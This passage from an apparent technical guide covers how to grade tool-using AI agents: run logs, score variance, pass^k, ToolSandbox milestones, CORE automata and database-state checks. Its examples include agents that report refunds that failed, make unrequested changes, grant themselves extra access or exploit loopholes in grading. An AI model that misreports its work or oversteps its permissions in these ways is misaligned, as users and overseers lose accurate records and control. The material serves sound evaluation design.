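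To pin versions, Zhong and colleagues attach to each run a record of the task files, model, prompt template, parser, environment image, evaluator and policy for random seeds. A provider can still change a hosted model, but the record can help a tester work out why a score changed. The researchers also exclude runs with incomplete logs or no final verdict.

The decision to exclude or repeat a run should depend on whether the infrastructure failed, regardless of how the agent did. If an agent passes 75% of attempts and the tester repeats every failure once, the score rises to almost 94% even though the agent hasn't improved. The Harness Lab software of Vaghasiya and colleagues can rerun failed cases and merge the results with the rest, which is safe only if the tester limits reruns to technical failures.

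An agent with command-line access may be able to edit any file on its machine, so the harness should write the log to separate storage. The agent also should not be able to read the checks or the expected final state. For slow operations, Casheekar and Tangirala suggest also recording a job number, so the tester can later check with the service whether the job finished. With a complete log and a saved final state, a tester can apply new checks to old runs without paying to run the agent again.

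### The LiveMCPBench reruns

*LiveMCPBench* (2025) tests agents on 95 tasks with real tools, which they reach through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same setup on these tasks 23 times. The scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

The grader is a likely source of the spread. For each task in each run, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a new list of key points and then judged the agent's work against it, so even the requirements could change from run to run. But the agent also attempted every task afresh. Vaghasiya and colleagues say in their results section that the spread combines variation in the agent and the grader, although when describing their method they call this kind of spread "attributable solely to evaluation stochasticity", meaning randomness in the grading.

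A short calculation shows how much spread to expect from chance. Suppose every task has a 69.4% chance of passing, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the score is then

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points.

A standard deviation of 4.7 points is the most that independent tasks with that mean can produce, because tasks that always pass or always fail add no variation. If 50 tasks always passed, 13 always failed and 32 had an even chance, the mean would be almost the same but the standard deviation would be only 3.0 points. At 4.7 points, 23 runs would typically span about 18 points from lowest to highest, and the observed span was 18.9.

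Nearly all of the spread could therefore have arisen even with a perfectly consistent grader, if the agent's success on most tasks was largely luck. An erratic grader could also have produced it, because the calculation is the same whether the agent's work or the grader's verdict changes. The observed 5.4 is a little above 4.7, but the excess could easily be chance, because 23 runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, with a 95% interval of about 4.2 to 7.6 points. The excess could also come from something that made many tasks pass or fail together, such as a service outage.

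To isolate the grader, a tester has to keep the agent's work fixed and grade it repeatedly, which *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) calls trajectory rescoring. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe this experiment but did not run it. It could go as follows:

1. Save the messages, logs and results of five full runs.
2. Grade each saved run ten times with one fixed list of key points per task. Any change in a run's score comes from the grader's verdicts.
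3. Grade the same runs ten more times with new key points each time. Any extra variation comes from rewriting the requirements.
4. Return to the fixed key points and compare the average scores of the five runs. Differences that remain after allowing for the grader's noise come from the agent and its tools.

The variances of independent sources add. If steps 2 and 3 showed that the grader alone causes a standard deviation of 3 points, the agent and everything else would account for √(5.4² − 3²), or about 4.5 points. With a code check, step 2 should show no variation. Any variation there means the check has a bug, such as reading today's date instead of the date in the log.

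*The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes a small version of this experiment for a model grader that tests web pages. The grader scored one saved page from each of two models five times, on an Elo scale like that used in chess. Its scores had a standard deviation of 8.5 points for Claude Opus 4.7's page and 11.4 for Qwen3.7's. For Claude, variation from generating the page was only slightly larger, at 10.4. Both the agent and the grader added meaningful noise there, though five gradings of one page are too few to tell which added more.

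### Pass@k, pass^k and the number of runs

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent is reliable. For *k* attempts at a task, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%.

A tester can't calculate either measure from the benchmark's average alone. Suppose one agent has a 75% chance on every task, while another always passes three quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest. Both average 75%, but pass^3 is 42% for the first agent and 75% for the second. The calculation has to be done for each task and then averaged. If a task has *c* passes in *m* runs, Bjarnason and colleagues use

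pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 8 passes in 10 runs, pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47%. Simply cubing 0.8 gives 51%, and this shortcut overestimates reliability on average.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on DeepSWE-preview succeeded on 34.4% of attempts. Its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, was 52.9%, and its pass^5, the chance that all five succeed, was 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass^5 would be only about 0.5%, so the agent must have solved some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

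Pass@k suits work where someone can try several times and recognise a good result, such as a code fix that comes with tests. Pass^k is the better measure for the booking agent, because each customer gets one attempt and a failed one may leave a wrong charge on a card. Among the twelve voice systems in EVA-Bench, the median gap between the two measures was 0.44 on accuracy. Both measures assume independent attempts, so if one run can change the next, as in Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment, pass^k no longer estimates the chance of *k* separate successes.

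The number of runs to make depends on how much scores vary and how small a difference matters. Let σ be the standard deviation of the benchmark score between runs and δ the difference between two agents, both in percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

*n* = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

runs of the whole benchmark. This standard formula reproduces the figures that Bjarnason and colleagues give. At their median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. At LiveMCPBench's 5.4 points, a 5-point difference takes 19 runs and a 2-point difference takes 115. A tester can estimate σ from a first batch of about ten runs, then decide whether the difference is worth the cost of detecting.

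Adding tasks also reduces σ. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves it if the new tasks resemble the old ones and vary independently. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. With 50 tasks, an average near 50% and one run per agent, σ can be as high as 7 points, in which case the test would reliably detect only differences of about 28 points or more.

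Repeating the same tasks makes the score more precise for those tasks only. The average of the 23 LiveMCPBench runs has a standard error of about 1.1 points, but a different set of 95 tasks could easily give an average several points higher or lower. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeats a single coding task 52 times for each pairing it tested. The results show in detail how much identical runs differ, but they can't show how the agents would rank on other tasks.

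## Writing milestones and matching them to a run

Even with a repeatable environment, the tester still has to decide what a run must contain. A milestone can require an outcome, such as a reservation in the database, or a step along the way, such as an identity check before the booking. Agents that break the rules can pass if the milestones require too few steps, and agents that do the task correctly can fail if the milestones require too many.

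### When the path is part of the task

Anthropic advises that grading what an agent produced is often better than grading the path it took. Its engineers found checks for a fixed sequence of tool calls too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test designers did not expect. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) similarly criticizes benchmarks that compare every run with a single reference path, and adds that this method scales poorly.

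Yet the same Anthropic guide includes an illustrative refund test that checks the log for calls that verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. This is compatible with the advice because an identity check leaves no trace in the refunds table, and a company wants it even when the customer turns out to be genuine. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, a position paper, argues for grading the path because a score based on outcomes can hide skipped critical steps. However, the refund test doesn't specify the order of the calls, so an agent that issued the refund before verifying the customer's identity could pass.

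To decide whether a step needs a milestone, a tester can imagine a run that skips the step but still reaches the right final state, and ask whether anyone would have grounds to object. The airline would object to a booking made without the identity check. Nobody would object if the agent found the 9:40 flight by listing every flight that day instead of filtering by time, so a milestone that requires the filter only reflects how its author would have done the search.

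Look-ups are harder to classify. An agent has to find a contact's phone number somewhere, but it might find it in the contact list or in an old message. It is safer to check that the right number appears in the later tool call, whichever tool supplied it. Other steps must have happened if a later step succeeded. For example, if a phone can't send messages without cellular service, a sent message proves that the service was on. A separate milestone for that setting only helps to show how far a failed run got.

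The agent also needs to know about any path requirement. Anthropic's rule is that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description, so if the grader checks for an identity check, the agent's instructions need to include the policy that requires it.

### How ToolSandbox scores a run

ToolSandbox, a 2024 benchmark by Lu and colleagues, gives an agent 34 tools for jobs such as sending messages, setting reminders and changing phone settings. At each turn (a message between the user, the agent and the tools), the software saves a snapshot of all the databases, the conversation so far and the log.

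Whoever writes a task arranges its milestones in a directed graph with no loops, where an arrow from A to B means that A must come before B. Two milestones with no chain of arrows between them can occur in either order.

Each milestone comes with a rule that compares it with a snapshot and returns a similarity from 0 to 1. A milestone often describes a row in a database, and each column has its own comparison. A setting has to match exactly. For the text of a message, ToolSandbox uses ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If the *c* columns of a row have similarities *q*₁ to *q*_c, the similarity of the row is their geometric mean:

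row similarity = (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*_c)^(1/*c*)

A zero in any column therefore makes the row's score zero. When a milestone describes several rows, the program pairs the expected rows with the actual ones to get the highest geometric mean.

The program then looks for the best match between the milestones and the run. A match *f* assigns each of the *m* milestones *v*₁ to *v*_m to a snapshot, and the order of those snapshots must respect the arrows. The score is the highest average similarity that any permitted match achieves:

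score₊ = max over *f* of (1/*m*) × Σ sim(*v*ᵢ, *f*(*v*ᵢ))

Forbidden events have a graph of their own, and the program calculates score₋ for it in the same way. The final score is

score = score₊ if score₋ = 0, and 0 otherwise.

### Sending a message while cellular service is off

In Lu and colleagues' main example, a user asks the agent to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. The user doesn't mention this. The agent can find out from the error that the sending tool returns, and then has to turn the service on and try again. The task has four milestones:

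1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent calls the contact-search tool with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the message-sending tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The messages database contains a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The table shows an invented run of this task. Suppose the expected text has 12 words, the agent's text has 13, and they share 8 words in the same order. Their ROUGE-L similarity is 2 × 8 / (12 + 13) = 0.64. The phone number matches exactly, so its similarity is 1, and milestone 4 scores √(1 × 0.64) = 0.8. To keep the example simple, milestone 3 checks only the tool's name and the phone number. Bold figures mark the best match.

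| Turn | What happens | 1: service on | 2: contact search | 3: sending call | 4: stored message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the agent to text a friend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The agent searches the contacts | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The agent tries to send the message and gets an error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | The agent turns on cellular service | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | The agent sends the message | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0.8 |
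| 6 | The agent tells the user | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0.8** |

The failed call at turn 3 fits milestone 3, but milestone 1 has to come first, so the program matches milestone 3 to the call at turn 5 instead. The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.95. The failed attempt doesn't lower the score, because ToolSandbox leaves efficiency out of the milestone score and counts turns separately. An agent that turned on the service before it searched the contacts would also get 0.95.

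The search for the best match is small. ToolSandbox runs average about 14 turns. If four milestones each match a different turn and have two permitted orders, there are 1,001 ways to choose the turns and so 2,002 matches to compare.

An agent that turns on the service, finds the contact and stops meets milestones 1 and 2 and scores 0.5. Another agent does the same but then sends the right text to the wrong person. It fails milestone 3 because the number is wrong, and it gets √(0 × 1) = 0 on milestone 4, so it also scores 0.5. With an ordinary average across columns, it would have got 0.5 on milestone 4 for the text and 0.625 overall, more than the agent that stopped. The geometric mean removes that advantage but leaves the two runs tied, even though most users would much prefer an unsent message to one sent to the wrong person. The author can separate them by making any new message to another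 number a forbidden event, which gives the second agent a score of 0.

### Making an order binding

An arrow between two milestones in the graph restricts the order in which they are matched to turns, but an agent can earn credit for the second without meeting the first. For example, a refund task might have two milestones, a call that verifies the customer's identity and then a row in the refunds table. Under ToolSandbox's formula, an agent that issues the refund without verifying the customer still gets half the marks, because the program can match the missing check to an early turn with a similarity of 0 and give full credit for the refund.

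An agent that pays first and verifies afterwards may score even higher. Suppose it pays the refund at turn 5 and verifies at turn 8. The refund is still in the table at turn 9, so if the refund milestone only requires the row to exist, the program can match the verification milestone to turn 8 and the refund milestone to turn 9. This satisfies the required order, so both milestones score 1 even though the agent paid first. A state persists after the call that created it, so an arrow leading to a state isn't enough to establish when the state came about.

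The author can avoid this by requiring the refund call instead of the row, which lowers the score for paying first to 0.5. For a stricter test, ToolSandbox can also check whether a database changed between two milestones, so an author could require the refunds table to stay the same until the identity check. A related check looks for the output of one call in a later call, for example to confirm that the agent texted the number that the contact search returned. This helps when the author can't know the right value in advance.

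*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter matching rule. A milestone counts only once the agent has met every milestone that must come before it, so an agent that skipped the identity check would get no credit for the refund. But one unnecessary milestone near the start of the graph can block all credit for what follows, so this rule suits graphs whose author is sure that every milestone is necessary.

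A forbidden event is the natural choice for an absolute rule, but it needs careful wording because any similarity above zero triggers it. Under ROUGE-L, one shared word is enough, so a forbidden event that compares only message text could reduce a harmless run's score to zero because a message contained the word "the". Exact comparisons avoid this. The formula also makes it hard to forbid a sequence. If the author enters two events that are harmful only together, either one alone raises the average above zero and fails the run.

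### The 1,032 scenarios and the scores of 2024

ToolSandbox has 1,032 test scenarios, which two experts at Apple prepared. One of them began with simple requests that need a single call, such as a reminder to buy chocolate milk at an exact timestamp, latitude and longitude. This expert then made each request harder, for example by:

- replacing the numbers with "tomorrow 5PM" and the name of a shop
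- leaving out details so that the agent has to ask
- switching off the Wi-Fi
- removing the tool that gives the current time, which makes the task impossible

The expert also reworded the requests and kept the same milestones for them. The other expert then tried to complete the tasks as the agent, seeing only what a model would see. Finally, the team ran at least four rounds with several models to check the milestones against correct and incorrect runs.

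The 1,032 scenarios probably contain far fewer independent tasks. Lu and colleagues present tools to the agent in eight ways, with different numbers of irrelevant tools or with names and descriptions scrambled or removed. Every category count they publish is a multiple of eight, which suggests 129 tasks in eight versions each. This makes the milestones less work to write, but one faulty milestone can affect eight scenarios.

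Lu and colleagues check most changes of state through the databases, so an agent is usually free to choose how it makes them. Look-ups and calculations leave no change to inspect, so some milestones require a call to a particular tool. The 296 milestones tied to the current-time tool seem fair, since an agent has no other reliable way to know the time. The 56 tied to the unit-conversion tool are more doubtful. Lu and colleagues say that agents may work out such values unaided, but an agent that correctly converts miles to kilometres without the tool would miss a milestone that requires the call.

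The simulated user, played by GPT-4o, made a mistake in about 8% of runs, and the rate was nearly the same for three of the strongest agents. Most of these mistakes were invented facts. In one case, the simulated user was instructed to postpone a reminder and, when the agent asked for details, made up what the reminder was about. An agent that acts on invented details can fail a milestone even if it did nothing wrong. Lu and colleagues told the simulated user what it did and didn't know and showed it sample conversations. Compared with giving it only its goal, this cut invented facts from 12.4% of runs to 7.0% and failures to follow instructions from 6.2% to 0.8%.

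The benchmark's published scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show a problem with tests that reward an agent for holding back. In the impossible scenarios, the forbidden event is usually a call that the agent could make only by inventing something. For example, GPT-4 had no way to get the current time, so it made up a timestamp, passed it to a tool that calculates time differences, and scored 0. The scores in the "possible tasks" column are averages of the published category scores, weighted by the number of scenarios.

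| Model | All tasks | Possible tasks | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 81.6 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 72.5 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.6 | 77.6 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.4 | 55.9 | 76.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8 | 16.7 | 76.8 |

Mistral 7B had the best score of all 13 models on the impossible tasks and one of the worst on the rest. It often failed to call any tool, and an agent that does nothing never triggers a forbidden event. Lu and colleagues call its high score a side effect, not a strength. Mistral earned 56% of its total score on the impossible tasks, which make up about a fifth of the benchmark. Claude 3 Opus also ranked above GPT-3.5 Turbo overall because of these tasks, although GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on the tasks an agent could complete. A tester should report the two kinds of task separately, and can run an agent that does nothing to see how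 many points it gets.

Larger models also lost points by making dependent calls in parallel, such as turning on the Wi-Fi and searching the web. ToolSandbox makes these calls conflict whenever it detects them. This enforces the order, so the task author doesn't need a milestone for it. On tasks that depend on settings like these, GPT-4 scored 69.2, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.6.

More recently, Shi and colleagues ran four newer models on 509 ToolSandbox scenarios that need no outside services. The models scored between 73.6 and 78.8 under the original scoring method. The scenarios and the simulated user differ from those used in 2024, when GPT-4o scored 73.0, so these figures don't show how much agents have improved since then.

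### CORE and the list of valid paths

ToolSandbox permits anything the task's author did not forbid. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) does the opposite and treats any call the author did not provide for as harmful. It describes each task as a finite automaton, which is a set of situations, each with a list of allowed calls and the situation each call leads to. For a bank transfer, the automaton might allow the transfer call only after authorization.

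As the agent works, the program follows its calls through the automaton. A call can move the task forward, leave the situation unchanged or be harmful. If a call is harmful, the program records it and stays in the same state. The program then removes the harmless calls that changed nothing and compares the remaining calls with the valid paths. CORE reports five measures.

| Measure | Calculation |
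|---|---|
| Path correctness | 1 − 2*d* / (*a* + *b* + *d*), where *a* is the number of remaining calls, *b* the length of the closest valid path and *d* the number of edits that separate them |
| Path correctness with order | The average of path correctness and a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the shared calls keep their order |
| Prefix criticality | 1 minus the weighted share of harmful calls, with more weight on early ones |
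| Harmful-call rate | Harmful calls divided by all remaining calls |
| Efficiency | The length of a valid path divided by all the calls in the run |

In one task, the agent must send a message from Alice to Bob but sends it three times. The second and third calls are harmful, so the harmful-call rate is 2/3 and the efficiency is 1/3. If each call has half the weight of the one before it, prefix criticality is 1 − (0.5 + 0.25) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.57. The path-correctness formula gives 0.33, but the paper prints 0.50.

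Another task tells the agent to check whether a sentence is in the terms of service and, if it is, to take a compliance measure. The agent took the measure without checking. The sentence was there, so the final state was correct and a state check from BFCL passed the run. CORE gave it a path correctness of 0.50 because one of two required calls was missing. To detect the missing call, the automaton must have separate situations for before and after the agent checks the terms. Otherwise that call would count as a harmless one that changes nothing, and the program would drop it from the comparison.

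CORE can also catch harm that the agent later undoes, such as a transfer to the wrong account followed by its reversal. The final balance is right, but a network failure between the two calls would have left the money in the wrong account. ToolSandbox has a snapshot of every turn, so it can catch this too if the author thought to forbid the transfer.

Michelakis and colleagues tested eight small models in simulated settings such as a farm, a smart home and a bank. On simple calculations and database updates, CORE largely agreed with BFCL's checks. On legal-compliance tasks, BFCL's state check passed every run, but path correctness averaged only 0.41. Some of the gap arose because the models skipped required checks. The rest is hard to interpret, because a valid route missing from the automaton would lower path correctness in the same way as a harmful one. The researchers checked each automaton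 by hand but did not compare the scores with human verdicts on the runs.

Complete lists of paths also grow quickly. If an agent can take five steps in any order, there are 120 possible sequences. An automaton needs 32 situations to cover them, one for each combination of finished steps, while a ToolSandbox graph needs five milestones and no arrows. In *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025), people identify which tools depend on which others, and a program generates every valid sequence. In the paper's example, four tools for making slides about popular films give five valid paths. As the agent acts, the program discards the paths that no longer fit, and it stops matching if a call fits none of them.

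The choice between the two approaches depends on which mistake is worse. If an unexpected call could transfer money or move machinery, it makes sense to treat all unexpected calls as harmful and accept some false fails. For an assistant that mostly searches and reads, ToolSandbox's permissive approach will usually give fairer scores.

### Generating milestones automatically

Both approaches take a lot of expert time. Lu and colleagues say that writing milestones, especially required ones in the middle of a run, takes deep knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision, and that this limits the size of their benchmark. Flynt lists making milestones easier to write as future work. Researchers have since tried to generate milestones from task descriptions and from examples of successful runs.

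Shi and colleagues use a language model to generate roughly six candidate graphs for each task. The model receives the request, the list of tools and a description of the initial state, but no reference solution. A program rejects candidates that name nonexistent tools, contain loops or pass values of the wrong type from one call to the next. It then keeps the milestones and arrows that appear in a majority of the remaining candidates.

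The vote removes steps that only one or two candidates include, but it keeps optional steps that they all include. If the model always looks up a contact by name, the vote will keep that search even though a search by date would work too. Shi and colleagues try to prevent this by prompting for different strategies.

They compared the generated graphs with the experts' graphs for ToolSandbox. About 84% of the tool operations in the generated graphs also appeared in the experts' graphs, and the generated graphs contained 82% of the experts' operations. An unneeded operation can make a correct run fail. If the errors were spread evenly, a task with three generated operations would have no errors among them only 59% of the time (0.84³), though errors probably cluster in the harder tasks. About forbidden events, 92% of the generated ones also appeared in the experts' graphs, but the generated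 graphs missed a quarter of the experts' forbidden events. ToolSandbox has been public since 2024, so the model may have seen some of its tasks in training, and results on a private set of tools could be worse.

Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, start instead with two to ten successful runs. Their program merges the runs into one graph and looks for states that every path to the successful end passes through. If an agent opens a code editor and sometimes sees a loading screen, the loading screen is optional because some paths avoid it, but the editor's main window is essential. A new run passes if it contains all the essential states in the right order and ends in the right state, even if it contains other states too. The states are screenshots, and a language model decides whether two are equivalent when simpler image comparisons can't, so the check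 doesn't rely on code alone.

After learning from three successful runs, the program correctly judged all 25 of the others (11 successes and 14 failures). This is encouraging but weak evidence. With no false fails among only 11 successes, the actual false-fail rate could still be as high as 24%. The failures were also fairly uniform, since 11 of the 14 came from a machine that lacked the editor extension under test.

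Three runs are also too few to distinguish required steps from habitual ones. If an agent takes an unnecessary step 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that all three runs include it and the program treats it as essential. With ten runs, the chance falls to 11%. Runs from several agents would probably help more than extra runs from one, because different agents are less likely to share a habit.

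Successful runs don't contain forbidden events, so this method can't learn them, and the model-written graphs miss many. An expert who reviews generated milestones should therefore start with the forbidden events. People tend to notice an unnecessary milestone when a good run fails and someone reads the log. But a missing forbidden event lets bad runs pass, and people have less reason to check runs that passed.

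## Checking tool calls, state changes and the agent's claims

A milestone may require the refund tool to receive the right arguments, the database to end in the right state, or the agent's final message to be true. Each requirement needs an exact rule, because a rule that is too strict can fail a correct run over a date format, while one that is too loose can pass a run that refunded the wrong card.

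### Matching a call to its reference

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, compare the structure of a call with that of a reference call instead of running the tool. The benchmark can therefore cover thousands of functions without a working copy of every tool.

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a port of the benchmark to another testing framework, includes an item about a loaded die. The user says the die lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. BFCL grades this item by running the function and comparing the results, but the call also illustrates structural matching.

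A parser first turns the text of the call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), with the function's name at the top and a branch for each argument. This removes differences in spacing and punctuation. A program then compares the tree with the reference. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes the matching rules, and Zhu and colleagues restate them in UniACE as instructions for a model grader:

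- The function's name must match exactly, including capital letters.
- The argument names must match, and extra arguments count as invented.
- Values must have the right type, and lists must have the same order.
- If a task needs several calls, their number must match and every one must be correct.

A call with p=60 or with the extra argument sides=6 would fail. For tasks with several turns, BFCL also checks the state after each turn, according to EvalScope's *bfcl v3*, a guide to running the benchmark.

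A program treats "12 May 2026" and "2026-05-12" as different values unless it first converts them to one form, which is called normalisation. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a study by Bhaskar Gurram, ignores capitals, extra spaces and accents, and converts dates and times to standard formats. It also ignores the order of a meeting's attendees, whereas BFCL's rule for lists would reject an invitation that named the same two people in reverse order. Neither rule suits every list, since the order of stops in an itinerary matters.

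Gurram switched off or varied 20 such choices one at a time. Average accuracy fell most, from 46.8% to 44.1%, when Gurram stopped normalising times. The ranking of the models never changed.

Normalisation can also hide real errors. If a booking tool rejects "12 May 2026", a check that converts the date will pass a call that failed. Similarly, two kilograms equal 2,000 grams, but an argument of 2 is wrong if the tool expects grams. A safe rule is to treat two forms as equal only if the tool treats them as equal.

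*CONFETTI* (2025) scores text arguments with AlignScore, a model that estimates how well two texts agree, and requires all other types to match exactly. Scoring text this way is reasonable for the body of an email but dangerous for an account number stored as text, where one wrong digit could send a payment to someone else.

*RGFC* (2026) checks arguments against the user's request. Text values must appear in the request as whole words, and numbers must match a number there. Taken literally, this rule would accept 20 in the die example but reject 5 and 0.6, because the user wrote "five" and "60%". The check skips values that have no basis in the request, such as a ticker symbol that the agent infers from a company's name.

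Agents also get values from tools, so a fuller check would accept any value that appears in the request or in an earlier tool result. This check would have caught a mistake reported in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint study by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes. Agents that had to email a colleague guessed the address instead of looking it up, and six times they left "capital" out of the company's domain name.

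The log should record both the arguments the agent requested and those the tool executed. Suppose an agent requests a $40 refund, but a faulty payment tool pays $30. A check that reads only the request would pass the run, even though the customer is still owed $10. The log still needs the requested amount, because it shows that the agent wasn't to blame.

### Comparing the final state with a reference

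τ-bench compares the whole database. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more, and she wants to know both savings. The store's policy allows one return or exchange per order, so the correct result is a single change, the return of the bottle to the right credit card. The agent must also tell her both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. Yao and colleagues multiply the result of the database comparison by the result of the text search, so a run that fails either one scores zero.

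This method requires each task to have exactly one correct final state. If the customer's instructions don't name a payment method, the simulated user may choose a different card each time, so correct runs can end with different databases. Yao and colleagues tried each task with an agent, removed ambiguities from the instructions and repeated the process. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked those that agents rarely or never completed.

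A database comparison can catch policy violations that change the stored data. τ-bench's booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, although the airline's policy sets the free allowance by membership tier and cabin. An agent that misreads the policy stores the wrong number, so the comparison fails.

The grader builds the expected database by executing the reference calls. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) points out that such a grader has to access the same database it is grading. The grader should run the reference calls on a fresh copy, or the refund they make could appear among the agent's changes.

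The comparison should also preserve data types. In a case from *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, an agent chose the correct one of two email accounts, called the right tool and reported success. Its only error was storing a field as the wrong type. Such an error might be storing the text "true" instead of the Boolean value true. The user would not notice it, and a check that converted both values to text before comparing them would miss it.

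But Vaghasiya and colleagues found in their audit that a whole-database comparison also fails runs over trivial differences, such as punctuation in a note. Tests on chosen fields avoid this. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lets task authors choose among five criteria. Two of them, the database comparison and the search for required text, come from τ-bench. The others are tests on chosen fields, a search for required calls, and plain-language statements about the conversation, for example that the agent diagnosed the cause of a problem.

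The benchmark's telecom tasks use only tests on chosen fields. The simulated customer has a phone with its own tools, and the agent has to guide the customer through the repair. In a simple task, a function first turns on airplane mode. The solution is a call that turns it off, and the test checks whether the phone's service is "connected". A program generated 2,285 tasks by combining problems from 15 groups, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. For each task, the program confirmed that the tests passed after the full solution and that the problem remained until then. The simulated customer made errors in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in τ-bench's retail tasks, probably because its answers had to agree with the state of the phone.

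An agent can pass these tests with any sequence of actions that gets the phone working. An agent that also changed the customer's plan needlessly would pass unless a test checked the plan.

### Looking for changes nobody asked for

AppWorld, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether agents can use simulated versions of nine everyday applications, including Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. Its 750 tasks take an average of 9.8 calls. According to *ProST* (2025), each task has several hand-written assertions, and the final database has to satisfy all of them. The tests also check for unexpected changes, or collateral damage.

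*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a general method for finding such damage:

1. Start from the saved initial state and take every successful write from the log.
2. Replay those writes in order.
3. Check whether the result meets the user's goal.
4. Compare the writes with an explicit list of changes that the user authorised.

The list depends on both the request and what is in the database. "Cancel Friday's meeting with Sam" is clear if there is one such meeting, but not if there are two or if the meeting belongs to a weekly series. Like CORE, this method should catch an unauthorised change that the agent later reversed.

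An agent can do damage without changing the rows of a database, for example by granting itself extra access to complete a task. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) therefore compares permissions, settings and retention periods as well as data before and after each run. The databases also contain planted records that the agent should leave alone. The main measure counts a loss only if a record is still missing or altered after a recovery attempt, which separates permanent damage from mistakes that an administrator can undo. *ClawsBench* (2026), which simulates five office services, also compares the databases before and after a run and deducts points for unsafe changes.

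All of this requires a working database behind the tools. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* that building AppWorld took 14 months, roughly 100,000 lines of code and 1,800 unit tests. They propose having a language model infer the state from the conversation and the log instead. The model records a change only if the tool's reply indicates success, and a second model compares the inferred state with the expected one. The graders agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time. But language models also played the tools, so there was no real database to compare the inferred state with. This method is useful for trying out a product before its tools exist, but it gives up the main advantage of a code check, reading the state directly.

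### One refund under five checks

Suppose a customer bought a kettle and a toaster in separate orders and wants a refund for the kettle. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, lists typical errors in such cases, including a refund for the wrong item, a duplicate support ticket and a missing compensation record. The benchmark's program compares the final records with a reference and reports which fields differ, so a tester can see which error occurred.

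The table applies five checks to five invented runs:

- **Calls:** the log contains an identity check and then a refund request with the right order, item and amount.
- **Whole database:** the final database equals the reference.
- **Chosen fields:** the refunds table contains $40 for the kettle.
- **Unintended changes:** nothing changed except the refund, the kettle's status and the support ticket.
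- **Claims:** the reply agrees with what the tools returned.

Bold marks a verdict that would be wrong if the tester used that check alone.

| What happens | Right verdict | Calls | Whole database | Chosen fields | Unintended changes | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refund tool returns an error and the agent reports a refund | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| The agent refunds the kettle and also cancels the toaster, without saying so | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | **Pass** |
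| The agent refunds the kettle but words the ticket note differently from the reference | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The agent refunds $40 but tells the customer $45 | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail |
| The agent refunds the kettle without an identity check | Fail | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** |

Requiring a run to pass every check except the whole-database comparison gives the right verdict in all five rows. The whole-database comparison can replace two other checks and needs only one reference state, so it is a good choice when the tools store no free text. None of the five checks determines whether the kettle qualified for a refund, so the author has to decide that in advance. If the author gets it wrong, a run that issues the wrong refund will pass.

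### Checking what the agent reports

To check a claim, a program has to find the record that would support it. The record for "I have refunded $40" is a successful refund call, and the record for "your flight leaves at 9:40" is a tool result that contains the departure time. A claim that something doesn't exist is harder to check because the evidence is a search that covered the right places, as in GroundEval's case of the unopened Confluence page.

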